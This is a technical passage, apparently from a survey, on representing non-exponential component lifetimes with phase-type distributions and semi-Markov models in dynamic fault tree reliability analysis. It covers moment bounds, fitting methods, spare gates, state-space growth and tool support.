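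We still need to show that the squared jumps add up to at least M²/n on every route. We select the component's last exit from its first phase, then its last exit from the phase it enters next, and so on until it fails. This skips any loops, so we select at most n jumps, which together take the mean remaining life from M to zero. Since these jumps add up to −M, their squares add up to at least M²/n. If the starting phase is random, the variance is at least as large.

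O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, proved the stronger result that, among all lifetimes with n phases and the same mean, the Erlang also has the smallest expected overshoot past any deadline.

The squared coefficient of variation of a Weibull with shape parameter k is Γ(1 + 2/k)/Γ(1 + 1/k)² − 1, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At k = 2 this is 4/π − 1, or 0.273. By the bound, three phases cannot go below 0.333, so at least four are necessary. For a lognormal, the squared coefficient of variation is e^(σ²) − 1.

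The third moment has a similar limit. Osogami and Harchol-Balter had proved for acyclic distributions that

E(T) × E(T³) / E(T²)² ≥ (n + 2)/(n + 1),

and Weng and colleagues extended this to phase-type distributions with loops. For a Weibull with k = 2, the left side is 3π/8, or 1.178. Four phases can reach only 1.2, so an analyst who wants the right third moment as well needs at least five.

| Lifetime | Squared coefficient of variation | Fewest phases for mean and variance | Lower limit with third moment |
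|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 1.5 | 0.461 | 3 | 3 |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 0.273 | 4 | 5 |
| Weibull, k = 3 | 0.132 | 8 | 10 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 0.284 | 4 | 4 |

For a Weibull lifetime with a large shape parameter k, the number of phases needed grows roughly as 0.6k². A repair that always takes exactly ten hours has zero variance, which no finite number of phases can reproduce. With 100 phases, the standard deviation would still be at least an hour.

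These are minimum requirements, and a good fit may need more phases. *Phase-type fitting of scale functions for spectrally negative Levy processes* (2010) studies random processes with jumps, including jumps that follow a Weibull distribution with k = 2. Its results from a three-phase fit were 2% to 5% above the simulated means. Nine phases brought them within 1%, and fifteen gave nearly the same results as nine.

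Matrix-exponential distributions, a more general family, can go below the bound. They use the same formulas as phase-type distributions, but their entries need not be probabilities and rates. Battagliola and Peralta (2026), in *Least Variable Matrix-Exponential Distributions with Real Spectrum*, found the least variable members of a large class of them. For matrices of size n, the minimum is close to π²/n² when n is large. At n = 20 it is about 0.02, compared with 0.05 for an Erlang. But from n = 3 upwards, none of these least variable distributions is phase-type with any number of phases, because their densities touch zero at some positive times and a phase-type density is positive at all positive times. A Markov chain solver that requires states and rates therefore cannot take them as input.

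### Falling hazards as mixtures of exponentials

A Weibull with k below 1 has a squared coefficient of variation above 1, so the Aldous–Shepp bound does not restrict it. It is an exact mixture of exponentials. By Bernstein's theorem, a survival function is such a mixture if and only if its successive derivatives alternate in sign, starting with a negative first derivative. The Weibull survival function e^(−(t/η)^k) has this property when k is at most 1.

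In other words, a population in which every component has a constant hazard can have a Weibull lifetime overall, provided the hazards differ between components in the right way. For k = ½ and η = 1, the density of the hazard rate θ across the population is

g(θ) = e^(−1/(4θ)) / (2√π θ^(3/2)).

Half of the components have rates above 1.1, about 6% have rates above 100, and 2.5% have rates below 0.1. The components with the highest rates tend to fail first, as with Elerath's contaminated disks. A hyperexponential distribution replaces this continuous range of rates with a few values.

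This approach fails for k above 1 because the hazard of a mixture of exponentials never rises. It also fails for the lognormal, whose hazard rises from zero to a peak. *An Algorithm for Fitting Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Generalized Hyperexponentials* avoids this limitation by using generalised mixtures, in which some weights may be negative, but the result may not be a phase-type distribution.

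### The tail is always exponential

If a phase-type component survives for long enough, the probabilities of its possible phases settle down to fixed values. From then on, its hazard is practically constant. Asmussen and colleagues give the formula: for large t, S(t) behaves like

c t^(j−1) e^(−ηt),

where −η is the eigenvalue of Q with the largest real part (η here is a rate, not the Weibull scale), c is a constant and j is a whole number. In the two-phase example, the eigenvalues are −2 and −1, and the hazard approaches 1.

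A Weibull hazard with k above 1 grows without limit, so a phase-type hazard eventually falls below it. Any phase-type hazard eventually exceeds a lognormal hazard, which declines towards zero at long times. For example, a four-phase distribution can match the mean and variance of a lognormal with median 1 and σ = 0.5. The lognormal hazard peaks at about 1.85 near t = 1.75 and falls to 0.96 by t = 10, while the four-phase hazard keeps rising towards 3.28. At three times the median, the survival probability is 1.4% for the lognormal and 0.9% for the four-phase distribution. At five times the median, the probabilities are 0.064% and 0.005%, which differ by a factor of about 12.

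Adding phases postpones this disagreement but cannot remove it. One alternative is to use infinitely many phases, as *Fitting phase-type scale mixtures to heavy-tailed data and distributions* (2017) does by multiplying a phase-type lifetime by a random factor with infinitely many possible values. This method fitted the body of a Weibull with k = 0.5 very well. The lognormal was harder, because nobody knows a distribution for the random factor that gives exactly the right tail.

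In fault tree analysis, the tail of a lifetime distribution often does not matter. If a mission lasts 1,000 hours, a component's hazard at 30,000 hours has no effect on the probability that the system fails during the mission. The tail matters more when calculating a mean time to failure, or when a component must last several times its typical life.

### Matching two or three moments

Tijms's method gives a phase-type distribution with a chosen mean M and squared coefficient of variation c² below 1. It mixes two Erlangs that have the same rate and differ by one phase:

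1. Choose the whole number n for which c² is at least 1/n but less than 1/(n − 1).
2. Let the component pass through n − 1 phases with probability w, and n phases otherwise. If each phase has rate ν, the mean is (n − w)/ν and the second moment is n(n + 1 − 2w)/ν².
3. Set the ratio of the second moment to the squared mean equal to 1 + c² and solve for w:

   w = (nc² − √(n(1 + c²) − n²c²)) / (1 + c²).

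4. Set ν = (n − w)/M to get the right mean.

For the fuel pump, M is about 7,222 hours and c² is 0.461, so n = 3 and w = 0.62. The pump passes through two phases with probability 62% and three with probability 38%, and each phase lasts 3,029 hours on average. In this model, a new pump has a 29% chance of failing within 4,000 hours, and one that has already run for 4,000 hours has a 50% chance of failing within the next 4,000. The Weibull gave 30% and 48%, so three phases are enough to capture most of the ageing here.

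In *Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis for Systems with Nonexponential Failure Components*, Yuge and Yanagi (2013) used Tijms's method to extend their solution of dynamic fault trees from Erlang to general lifetimes. When the squared coefficient of variation, c², is above 1, two phases are enough. In this case, Sauer and Chandy used two parallel phases and Marie used a two-phase Coxian distribution, according to the review in *An Unconstrained Optimization Approach to Moment Fitting with Phase Type Distributions* (Sherzer, Resheff and Telek, 2025).

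Two lifetimes can have the same mean and variance but different shapes. For a Weibull with k = 2, Tijms's four phases give a third moment about 3% too high. Bobbio, Horváth and Telek published a method in 2005 that matches three moments with the fewest phases possible in an acyclic arrangement. LINE Solver's *aph_fit.m*, a program that implements it, proceeds as follows:

1. Make the moments independent of the time unit by computing E(T²)/E(T)² and E(T³)/(E(T)E(T²)).
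2. Starting from n = 2, increase n until n phases can produce both values. The second-moment value has a lower limit, and the third-moment value has a lower and an upper limit.
3. Compute the starting vector and the rates for that n.

The program's default maximum is ten phases, which could just be enough for k = 3 but not for much steeper hazards.

Matching many more moments used to be impractical. Telek and Horváth's methods match 2n − 1 moments with n phases, but the one for acyclic distributions becomes impractical above n = 8. Sherzer and colleagues accept an approximate match instead. They express the starting probabilities and rates as functions of unrestricted numbers, so gradient descent can adjust those numbers and always produce a valid phase-type distribution. In most cases, their method matched up to 20 moments with errors below about 0.5%, using up to 100 phases. Runs usually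 took minutes and never more than a few hours. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible number of phases.

Matching more moments doesn't necessarily make a fault tree more accurate, because high moments depend mainly on the longest lifetimes and the probability of failure in a short mission depends on the shortest. Sherzer and colleagues' method can also match values of the distribution function at chosen times, and the mission time would be a natural choice.

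Simpler forms are still in use. *Extending Causal Metamodeling to a non-Markovian Queue* (2026) uses a sequence of exponential phases with different rates to approximate gamma, Weibull and beta distributions. For the Weibull and beta, it solves n nonlinear equations to match the first n moments with n phases. The total time through such a sequence has a squared coefficient of variation of at most 1, so it cannot represent a Weibull with shape parameter k below 1.

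### Expectation–maximization

Moment matching reduces the data to a few moments. Asmussen and colleagues instead look for the starting vector and rates that make the observed failure times most probable.

This would be easy if the phases were visible. Suppose an engineer watched N components and recorded how many started in each phase (B_i), their total time in each phase (Z_i), and the number of jumps from phase i to phase j (N_ij). The best estimates would be p_i = B_i/N for the starting probabilities and N_ij/Z_i for the rates, with failures counted as another kind of jump. Real data contain only the failure times, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

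- **Expectation.** Using the current estimates, compute the expected values of B_i, Z_i and N_ij given each failure time, and add them up over all components.
- **Maximization.** Put these expected values into the formulas above to get new estimates.

Suppose a component starts with equal probability in one of two parallel phases, with rates of 1 and 0.1 per month. If it failed after one month, the probability that it was in the fast phase is 80%, because the fast and slow phases have densities of 0.368 and 0.090 at that time. If it failed after ten months, the probability is only 0.1%. The expectation step therefore counts the early failure as 0.8 of a component in the fast phase and the late one as almost none. For larger arrangements of n phases, Asmussen and colleagues compute the expected values by solving n(n + 2) linear differential equations.

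No iteration of the fitting algorithm lowers the likelihood of the data, and the fitted mean always equals the sample mean. A rate that starts at zero stays at zero, so an analyst can keep the fit Coxian by starting with a Coxian form. The same algorithm can fit a known distribution, such as a Weibull, by treating it as a set of weighted failure times on a grid. Olsson extended the method to components that had not failed when observation ended, which are common in reliability data.

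The drawback is that fitting is slow. Asmussen and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 10,000 iterations per fit. On their 1990s workstation, ten iterations on 100 observations took 0.3 seconds with two general phases and 170 seconds with ten phases. The fit can also depend on the starting values. Two random starts gave different ten-phase fits to the same uniform distribution, probably because the algorithm stopped at different local maxima.

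They fitted a Weibull with k = 1.5 using two phases and then six. By the Aldous–Shepp bound, the two-phase fit must have too much variance, however long the algorithm runs. They also fitted two lognormals with mean 1, with σ = 0.8 and σ = 1.8. (The paper gives these values as σ², but the stated mean of 1 is correct only if they are σ.) The more variable lognormal needed only two phases for a very good fit, while the other needed four. They judged these fits mainly on the bulk of the distribution, where most failures occur, so the results are not evidence of accuracy in the tail.

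*An approach to non-homogenous phase-type distributions through multiple cut-points* (2025) lets the rates change at fixed ages. The algorithm estimates a separate rate matrix for each age interval by expectation–maximization, and the analyst tries different numbers and positions of cut-points. The model can then represent a sudden change in the hazard without a long row of phases. In a fault tree, though, the rates would again depend on each component's age, and the chain does not record those ages if components enter service at different times.

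### Fitting several time scales

Feldmann and Whitt's method, from 1998, suits lifetimes with a falling hazard spread over very different time scales. It builds a hyperexponential distribution one branch at a time, from the longest lifetimes to the shortest. It works because at late times the fast branches have almost died out, so the slowest branch alone determines the survival curve. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Automated Verification of Weibull Distributions for System Failure Rates*, describe the steps:

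1. Choose widely spaced times, each at least about ten times the next, and a multiplier smaller than that ratio.
2. At the latest time and at its multiple, find the weight and rate of the single exponential that passes through the survival curve at both points.
3. Subtract this exponential from the survival curve, and repeat with the remainder at the next time.
4. Give the last branch whatever weight is left, and choose its rate to match the curve at the earliest time.

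For a Weibull with k = ½ and η = 1, take the times 10, 1 and 0.1 and a multiplier of 3. The survival curve is e^(−√t), which is 0.0423 at t = 10 and 0.0042 at t = 30. The rate of the slowest branch is therefore (√30 − √10)/20 = 0.116, and its weight is 0.135. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Branch | Weight | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1347 | 0.116 |
| Middle | 0.4317 | 0.555 |
| Fast | 0.4336 | 8.39 |

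The mean of this mixture is 1.99, compared with 2 for the Weibull, although the method does not use the mean. At t = 5, the mixture's survival probability is 0.102, compared with 0.107 for the Weibull. The largest error is at very early times, around t = 0.02, where the mixture gives 0.93 and the Weibull 0.87. Adding a branch with a shorter time scale would reduce this error.

### Weibull lifetimes in a probabilistic model checker

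Lu and colleagues modeled satellite subsystems in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability that a model satisfies a stated property, such as failing within 15 years. They used data on 1,584 satellites launched between 1990 and 2008. A subsystem could be fully working, have a minor failure, lose its redundancy, have a major failure, or fail totally. Most transitions between these states had decreasing Weibull hazards.

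For falling hazards, they used Feldmann and Whitt's method with four branches because a fifth made little difference. With a scale of 5,000 years, the error in the failure probability was at most 0.01 at early times. With a scale of 50,000 years, the fit was accurate for the first 15 years but could be very poor much later.

In their published parameters for a gyroscope subsystem, the time from fully working to a minor failure follows a Weibull distribution with k = 0.448 and a scale of 12,526 years. The probability of this transition within 15 years is 4.79% under the Weibull and 4.77% under the four branches. The gap is much larger at 50,000 years, when the probability that the transition has still not happened is 15.6% under the Weibull but only 0.2% under the branches. This later error is harmless because no satellite lasts that long.

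Lu and colleagues used a plain Erlang distribution for rising hazards. They round 1/c² to the nearest whole number to get the number of phases, then set the rate to match the mean. This matches the variance only approximately, whereas Tijms's mixture would match it exactly with at most one more phase. They report an error of at most 0.05 in the failure probability over the first 15 years, which they accept to keep the model small.

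However, this figure cannot apply to all their transitions. For a battery going from lost redundancy to total failure, the fitted Weibull has k = 28.6 and a scale of 9 years, so nearly all failures happen at about the same age. Their rule would require 524 phases, but their table lists 20. With 20 phases, the probability of failure within eight years is 36%, compared with 3.4% under the Weibull.

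Lu and colleagues checked each distribution only in isolation. They left to future work how accurate the approximations are when a model of a whole satellite combines many of them.

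## Putting phase-type lifetimes into a dynamic fault tree

In the Markov chain of a dynamic fault tree, an exponential basic event is a single transition from working to failed at a constant rate. A phase-type basic event replaces this transition with a small chain of phases. The component counts as working in every phase, so only the last jump, to failure, affects the gates.

In this example, the priority-AND gate has inputs A and B, in that order. A's lifetime stays exponential, but B now has the two-phase lifetime from the previous section. B moves from phase 1 to phase 2 at rate 2 per year and fails from phase 2 at rate 1 per year. The chain now has six states instead of four, because B can be in either phase both while A works and after A has failed. When A fails, B stays in its current phase.

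The six-state chain keeps B's phase at this point, where the four-state chain lost B's age. If A fails after 0.1 years and B still works, B is in phase 2 with probability 17%, so its hazard just after A's failure is 0.17 per year. If A fails after two years and B still works, the probability is 93% and the hazard is 0.93 per year. The four-state chain uses the same rate for B in both cases.

B's age does not determine its phase. It may reach phase 2 within a week or, occasionally, still be in phase 1 after three years. But two components in phase 2 have the same distribution of remaining life, however old they are, so the chain does not have to record anything else about their past.

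### A spare gate with two-phase components

Suppose a spare gate has a primary and one spare, both with this two-phase lifetime, and the spare has dormancy factor α. Each state in the table lists the primary's phase and then the spare's, with × for a failed component. All rates are per year.

| State | Situation | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Spare waiting | to (2, 1) at 2; to (1, 2) at 2α |
| (2, 1) | Spare waiting | to (×, 1) at 1; to (2, 2) at 2α |
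| (1, 2) | Spare waiting | to (2, 2) at 2; to (1, ×) at α |
| (2, 2) | Spare waiting | to (×, 2) at 1; to (2, ×) at α |
| (1, ×) | Spare failed while waiting | to (2, ×) at 2 |
| (2, ×) | Spare failed while waiting | to (×, ×) at 1 |
| (×, 1) | Spare in use | to (×, 2) at 2 |
| (×, 2) | Spare in use | to (×, ×) at 1 |
| (×, ×) | Gate failed | none |

The dormancy factor α multiplies every rate of the waiting spare, not just its failure rate. When the primary fails, the chain jumps from (2, 1) to (×, 1) or from (2, 2) to (×, 2). The spare keeps its phase, and its rates return to their full values. A cold spare (α = 0) cannot leave phase 1 while it waits, so the chain reaches only five of the nine states. With exponential lifetimes, the same gate needs only four states.

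Multiplying every rate by α makes the spare age at α times the normal rate, as in the earlier fuel pump example. If the primary fails at time s, the spare has therefore failed by a later time t with probability F(αs + t − s). The gate has failed by time t with probability

∫ f(s) F(αs + t − s) ds,

where s runs from 0 to t. For a hot spare this is F(t)², the same as for an AND gate.

This formula depends only on the lifetime distribution, so any set of phases that represents that distribution gives the same result. A program can therefore rearrange the phases of a warm spare into a more convenient form.

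In DFTCalc, Arnold and colleagues build a warm spare from two copies of the phases, a slow one for waiting and a fast one for use. Activation moves the spare to the matching phase of the fast copy. This assumes that waiting causes the same wear as use, only more slowly, which is doubtful for a pump whose seals dry out on the shelf.

### Drawing a fresh lifetime at activation

The program in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) treats spares differently. It simulates the tree instead of solving a Markov chain, so it can use any lifetime distribution. It relies on the formal model from *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (Monti, D'Argenio and Budde, 2019), in which a spare has one lifetime distribution while in use and another while waiting. A clock starts at a random value from the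 relevant distribution and counts down, and the component fails when the clock reaches zero.

When the primary fails, the program draws a new time to failure from the spare's active distribution, so a spare that has waited for years starts active use as good as new. Budde and colleagues call this a simplification and leave more realistic versions to future work.

The difference can be large. For the two-phase gate above, the probabilities of failure within one year are:

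| Dormancy factor | Spare keeps its phase | Fresh lifetime at activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cold) | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 (warm) | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| 1 (hot) | 16.0% | 12.7% |

In the right-hand column, the spare's waiting lifetime is its active lifetime slowed by α. The two methods agree for a cold spare because it is still new when it takes over. The 12.7% for a hot spare is wrong because the gate should match an AND gate in that case, which gives 16.0%.

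A fresh draw introduces no error if the active lifetime is exponential, whatever the waiting distribution. Of the seven case studies that Budde and colleagues tested, one has no spares and four have spares with exponential active lifetimes. The other two model railway equipment with high-voltage cabinets, whose active lifetimes are Rayleigh (Weibull with k = 2). There, the fresh draw makes the system look safer than it would if waiting caused wear.

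Separate distributions can account for the fact that components in storage may fail for different reasons from components in use, but drawing a new lifetime when a component is activated ignores any wear in storage. Phases can also represent the different causes of failure, but the analyst must then decide which active phase follows each waiting phase, which determines how much storage wear carries over into use.

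A simulation could also keep the spare's age s and draw its remaining life from the distribution for a component of that age. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2022) do this in *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation* so that copies of a partly completed simulation run develop independently. If F has no convenient inverse, their program draws whole lifetimes until one exceeds s, but only when F(s) is at most 0.75, which limits the average to four draws. Otherwise, it keeps the value it had already drawn. Setting s to a spare's effective age would give it the right remaining life at activation.

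### How the number of states grows

A component with four phases has five possible states, including failure. Ten such components have 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations of states, compared with 2^10 = 1,024 for ten exponential components. A solver can still handle ten million states, but fifteen components would have about 30 billion. Steeper hazards need more phases. A Weibull with k = 3 needs at least eight to match its mean and variance, and ten components with eight phases each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

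The true number is usually smaller, because all the combinations in which the system has failed can share one state. Symmetry can reduce it much further. If the ten four-phase components are identical and interchangeable, the chain needs to record only how many are in each of the five states. The number of ways to divide ten components among five states is

14! / (10! × 4!) = 1,001.

The corresponding number for exponential components is 11. With eight phases, it is 43,758.

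Components are interchangeable only if they have the same lifetime distribution and swapping them leaves the tree unchanged. Ten identical pumps under one AND gate are interchangeable. If five of them serve one subsystem and five another, the analyst can count each group separately, which gives 126² = 15,876 combinations. Two identical pumps under a priority gate are not interchangeable, because the order in which they fail matters.

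The model checker Storm uses symmetries in the tree to shrink the chain (*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020). When the chain is still too large, Storm can instead build part of it and compute lower and upper bounds on the result, adding states until the bounds are close enough.

Another approach is to divide the tree. Basgöze and colleagues solve each independent dynamic subtree as its own Markov chain, then replace it with a basic event that has the resulting failure probability. The remaining tree is static, so they can solve it with a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a logical formula. In their experiments, this was significantly faster than building one Markov chain for the whole tree. Ten four-phase components split evenly between two independent subtrees would need at most 2 × 5^5 = 6,250 states. The method does not help if the subtrees share a spare or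 if a dynamic gate at the top joins them.

### Why the gates preserve phase-type lifetimes

Suppose two independent inputs to a gate have phase-type lifetimes with m and n phases. While both work, their future behavior depends only on their current pair of phases. There are mn such pairs, and each jump changes only one of the two phases, at the same rate as if that input were alone. The gate fails when this finite chain reaches any of a certain set of states, which we can merge into one absorbing state. The gate's lifetime is therefore phase-type by definition.

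| Gate | Time of failure | Phases needed |
|---|---|---|
| OR | first failure | mn |
| AND | last failure | mn + m + n |
| Priority-AND (A before B) | B's failure, if A failed earlier | mn + n |
| Spare, cold | sum of the two lifetimes | m + n |
| Spare, warm | failure of the last working component | mn + m + n |

An OR gate fails from the pair (i, j) at the sum of the failure rates from phases i and j. An AND gate needs extra phases because one component keeps operating after the other has failed. Pulungan and Hermanns's *A Construction and Minimization Service for Continuous Probability Distributions* gives the matrices for the minimum, maximum and sum of two phase-type lifetimes, which correspond to the OR, AND and cold spare gates.

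A priority-AND gate may never fail, so its lifetime is infinite with some probability. If the gate fails, its time to failure is phase-type. In the first section's example, the gate fails with probability 80%. When it fails, it first passes through a phase with a mean of 800 hours, in which both components work, and then through a phase with a mean of 4,000 hours, in which only B works.

Crouzen and Pulungan's *Acyclic Phase-Type Distributions in Fault Trees* states the general theorem for static trees in which failures are permanent and can only bring the system closer to failure. If the basic events are phase-type, so is the top event, and if they are acyclic, the top event is too. The same reasoning applies to a dynamic tree without repairs, except that the tree may never fail. If every component is acyclic, each jump moves some component forward, so the chain can never return to an earlier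 state. Repairs introduce loops, so the time to the first system failure may not be acyclic, but it is still phase-type if the repair times are too.

These sizes and matrices are correct only if a gate's inputs are independent. If two gates share a component, an analyst can still build a finite chain for all the components together, but cannot combine the two gates as if they were independent.

### Reducing acyclic representations

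Combining gates in this way often produces more phases than the lifetime needs. For example, the formula gives three phases for an AND gate over two exponential components, each with a failure rate of 1 per year: both work, only the first works, and only the second works. It makes no difference which component fails first, so the last two phases can merge, leaving one phase with rate 2 followed by one with rate 1. The components in the spare gate above have this same two-phase lifetime.

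Redundant phases are harder to spot in larger chains, but algebra can find them. The Laplace transform of a lifetime T is the expected value of e^(−zT), as a function of z. For a phase-type lifetime it is a ratio of two polynomials, and a factor that appears in both is a sign of a redundant phase. For the AND gate, the three-phase version gives

2(z + 1) / ((z + 1)²(z + 2)) = 2 / ((z + 1)(z + 2)).

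One factor of z + 1 cancels, and the denominator that remains corresponds to phases with rates 1 and 2.

Pulungan and Hermanns turn this idea into an algorithm for acyclic lifetimes:

1. Rearrange the phases into a single row in order of their rates, with a starting probability for each phase.
2. Look for a phase whose factor cancels in the Laplace transform.
3. Remove it if the shorter row can produce the same lifetime with valid starting probabilities, and repeat until no more phases can go.

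The running time grows with the cube of the number of phases. The result is "almost surely" the smallest possible, meaning that exceptions exist but randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of producing one.

The running time is cubic, so it is better to reduce after each gate than to build the full chain and reduce it at the end. The *Case Studies* page for APHzip, a reduction program from the same research group, applies this to a computer with three processors, two memory modules and a bus. It fails if all the processors fail, both memories fail, or the bus fails. Every component has an Erlang lifetime with the same number of phases, and the mean lifetimes are 5 years for a processor, 3.3 for a memory and 7.1 for the bus.

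| Phases per component | States without reduction | Largest intermediate chain | States after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 37,625 | 450 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,596,000 | 1,950 | 249 |
| 20 | 81,488,000 | 8,100 | 519 |
| 50 | over 17 billion | 51,750 | 1,329 |
| 100 | over 1 trillion | 208,500 | 2,679 |

With n phases per component, the original size is ((n + 1)³ − 1) × ((n + 1)² − 1) × n, which grows as the sixth power of n. The reduced size is 27n − 21 in every row, which is the smallest possible. The system's survival function is a sum of terms of the form t^j e^(−ct), and multiplying out the components' survival functions gives exactly 27n − 21 different terms. A phase-type representation needs at least as many phases as there are terms.

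The example favours the method because all the processors are identical, and so are the memories. Components with different rates produce more distinct terms, so fewer phases cancel. A static tree like this one does not need a Markov chain, because its failure probability at time t follows directly from those of its components. The reduction is more useful when the computer is an input to a dynamic gate, such as the primary of a spare gate, because the analyst can then insert 519 phases instead of 81 million. But the reduced phases no longer show which processors have failed, so this works only if nothing else in the tree depends on the state of an individual processor.

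### Sequence probabilities from Erlang mixtures

Yuge and Yanagi use phases without building one large Markov chain. Their method computes sequence probabilities, such as the probability that A fails before B and both fail by time t. It then combines these in a Bayesian network (a graph of conditional probabilities) to get the probability of the top event. This works even if some basic events appear in several places in the tree.

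For Erlang lifetimes, the probability of a failure sequence can be calculated by counting phases. Suppose A fails after two phases and B after three, all with the same rate. While both work, the next phase to end is equally likely to be A's or B's, so the probability that A fails first is the probability of tossing two heads before three tails, which is 11/16, or 69%. If the rates differ, the coin is biased. If there is a deadline, the calculation must also include the time the phases take.

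For other lifetimes, Yuge and Yanagi use Tijms's mixtures of two Erlang distributions. The sequence probability is then a weighted average over all combinations of one Erlang per component. Two fuel pumps have four combinations, and a sequence of ten components has 1,024. The method avoids a large state space, but long sequences still require a lot of computation. Fitting only two moments also limits its accuracy, even when the sequence probabilities are computed exactly.

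### What the tools accept

DFTCalc reads fault trees in Galileo, a text format with one line for each gate or component. It accepts exponential and acyclic phase-type lifetimes, so an analyst with a Weibull component must first fit phases to it. Each basic event must also start in a single phase, but fitting programs often produce several possible starting phases. Arnold and colleagues therefore convert the fit to a Coxian form, which always starts in its fastest phase. The conversion is sometimes trivial, as with Tijms's version of the fuel pump, which starts with either two or three phases ahead of it. Equivalently, the pump can always start in phase 1 and, on leaving phase 2, fail with probability 62% or otherwise enter phase 3.

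DFTCalc translates each gate and component into its own small chain, then combines the chains one at a time. After each step, it merges states that have the same future behaviour. For a parallel computer with 20 processors in four groups, the final chain had 400 states, compared with 2,167 for an earlier program, and the analysis took about ten minutes. All the published test cases used exponential lifetimes, so we can't tell from them how much time phases would add. The 2013 version did not support repairs.

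For satellites, *Bridging Weibull Failure Models and CTMC Verification* (Wong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automatically converts Weibull lifetimes into phases for the PRISM model checker. This removes a manual step from earlier work by Lu and colleagues, but PRISM must still store and solve the resulting chain.

When the chain is too large, the main alternative is simulation, which needs to store only the current state. Standard Galileo has exponential, Weibull and lognormal lifetimes, and Budde and colleagues extended it to other distributions, including uniform repair times. Their largest railway model has 42 nodes but about 7 × 10^73 states, not counting the values of its 62 clocks.

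System failures may be too rare to observe in a plain simulation. Estimating a probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 384/p runs, or 38 billion if p is one in 100 million. Budde and colleagues therefore use importance splitting. When a run comes closer to system failure, the program makes several copies of it and gives each copy a smaller weight. They tested this on a system of Weibull and lognormal components that is down about five ten-millionths of the time. Plain simulation produced no usable estimate in ten three-hour attempts, while one version of splitting produced an estimate in five out of ten.

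A test model in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) would be very hard to convert into phases. Its components have exponential lifetimes in use, but their repair times are normal with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50, and their lifetimes while waiting as spares are Weibull with a shape of 5.6. By the Aldous–Shepp bound, matching the variances takes at least 100 phases for a repair and 24 for a waiting spare. Adding the active state gives each spare at least 125 states, so ten such spares would have about 10^21 combinations.

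## Semi-Markov models and the question of which clock restarts

Phases keep track of a component's age within an ordinary Markov chain by adding states. A semi-Markov process keeps the original states and lets the time spent in each one follow any distribution. It has a single clock, which measures the time since the current state was entered and resets at every jump. The model is exact if the components' ages also reset at these jumps, but may not be otherwise.

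### The kernel and the renewal equation

A matrix of functions called the kernel defines a semi-Markov process. Its entry Q_ij(t) is the probability that a process that has just entered state i makes its next jump within time t and lands in state j. Summing over j gives G_i(t), the distribution function of the time spent in state i. Once the process enters state i, its future does not depend on what happened before that entry.

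An ordinary Markov chain is a special case. If r_ij is the rate of jumping from i to j and r_i is the total rate of leaving i, then

Q_ij(t) = (r_ij/r_i)(1 − e^(−r_i t)).

In general, the kernel comes from a race between the events that could end the stay in state i. If components A and B are both new on entry to i, and A's failure leads to state j, then Q_ij(t) is the integral of f_A(x) × S_B(x) over x from 0 to t.

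Aslansefat (2023), in *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation*, gives an example with two such events. A machine runs until it fails (Weibull, k = 2, η = 2,000) or goes in for preventive maintenance (Weibull, k = 0.75, η = 10,000). Repair takes 1 time unit and maintenance 2, and the machine is as good as new after either. By the race formula, 77% of running periods end in failure, and the mean running period is about 1,483. The average stoppage is therefore 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 2 = 1.23, which gives the thesis's long-run availability of 99.917%. The semi-Markov model is exact here because both Weibull clocks restart after every stoppage.

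Let P_ij(t) be the probability of being in state j at time t after entering state i at time 0. It satisfies the Markov renewal equation,

P_ij(t) = δ_ij(1 − G_i(t)) + Σ_k ∫ q_ik(x) P_kj(t − x) dx,

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, q_ik is the derivative of Q_ik, and x runs from 0 to t. The first term covers the case in which the process has not yet left state i. In the second, the first jump happens at time x and leads to state k, and the process then has t − x left to get from k to j. The factor P_kj(t − x) is the probability for a process that has only just entered k, so this is where the clock restarts.

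Laplace transforms turn the integrals into products. If q(z) is the matrix of transforms of the functions q_ij, and g(z) is the diagonal matrix with the row sums of q(z), the solution is

p(z) = (1/z) (I − q(z))^(−1) (I − g(z)).

Inverting the transform p(z) gives the probabilities P_ij(t). A Weibull lifetime has no simple transform for most values of k, so it is often easier to solve the renewal equation numerically in small time steps.

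### A cold spare starts its life at the switch

A cold spare gate with one spare needs three states: the primary is in use (1), the spare is in use (2), and the gate has failed (3). With a perfect switch, the kernel has only two nonzero entries, Q_12(t) = F_A(t) for the primary and Q_23(t) = F_B(t) for the spare. From state 2, the renewal equation gives P_23(t) = F_B(t). Substituting this into the equation for state 1 gives

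P_13(t) = ∫ f_A(x) F_B(t − x) dx.

This is the distribution function of the sum of the two lifetimes, which is exactly the gate's failure time. The spare is new when the state clock returns to zero, so the clock reading equals the spare's true age from then on. If both components are the fuel pumps from the earlier examples (Weibull, k = 1.5, η = 8,000 hours), the gate fails within 8,000 hours with probability 17.9%. If the pumps had exponential lifetimes with the same mean, the probability would be 30.4%.

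An imperfect switch changes only the kernel. If the switch works with probability c, then Q_12(t) becomes cF_A(t), and a new entry Q_13(t) = (1 − c)F_A(t) represents the direct transition to failure. With c = 0.95, the gate's failure probability rises from 17.9% to 20.1%. Each further cold spare in the queue adds one state, and the result is still exact.

### Two components ageing side by side

When A fails at time s in a priority-AND gate, the state clock resets to zero, but B is already s hours old. As in the first section, B's true probability of failing within a further u hours depends on s, but the kernel entry for the new state can depend only on u.

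Replacing the kernel entry F_B(u) with the average of the true probability over all the times at which A might fail corrects the mean of the gate's failure time but not its distribution. Suppose B always lasts exactly ten years and A is equally likely to fail at any time in those ten years. The gate then always fails at exactly ten years. If B starts afresh when A fails, the model puts the gate's failure between 10 and 20 years, with a mean of 15. If the model uses the average instead, the mean is correct, but half of the gates fail before year ten. This happens because the average does not depend on when A failed, whereas B actually has less life left the later A fails.

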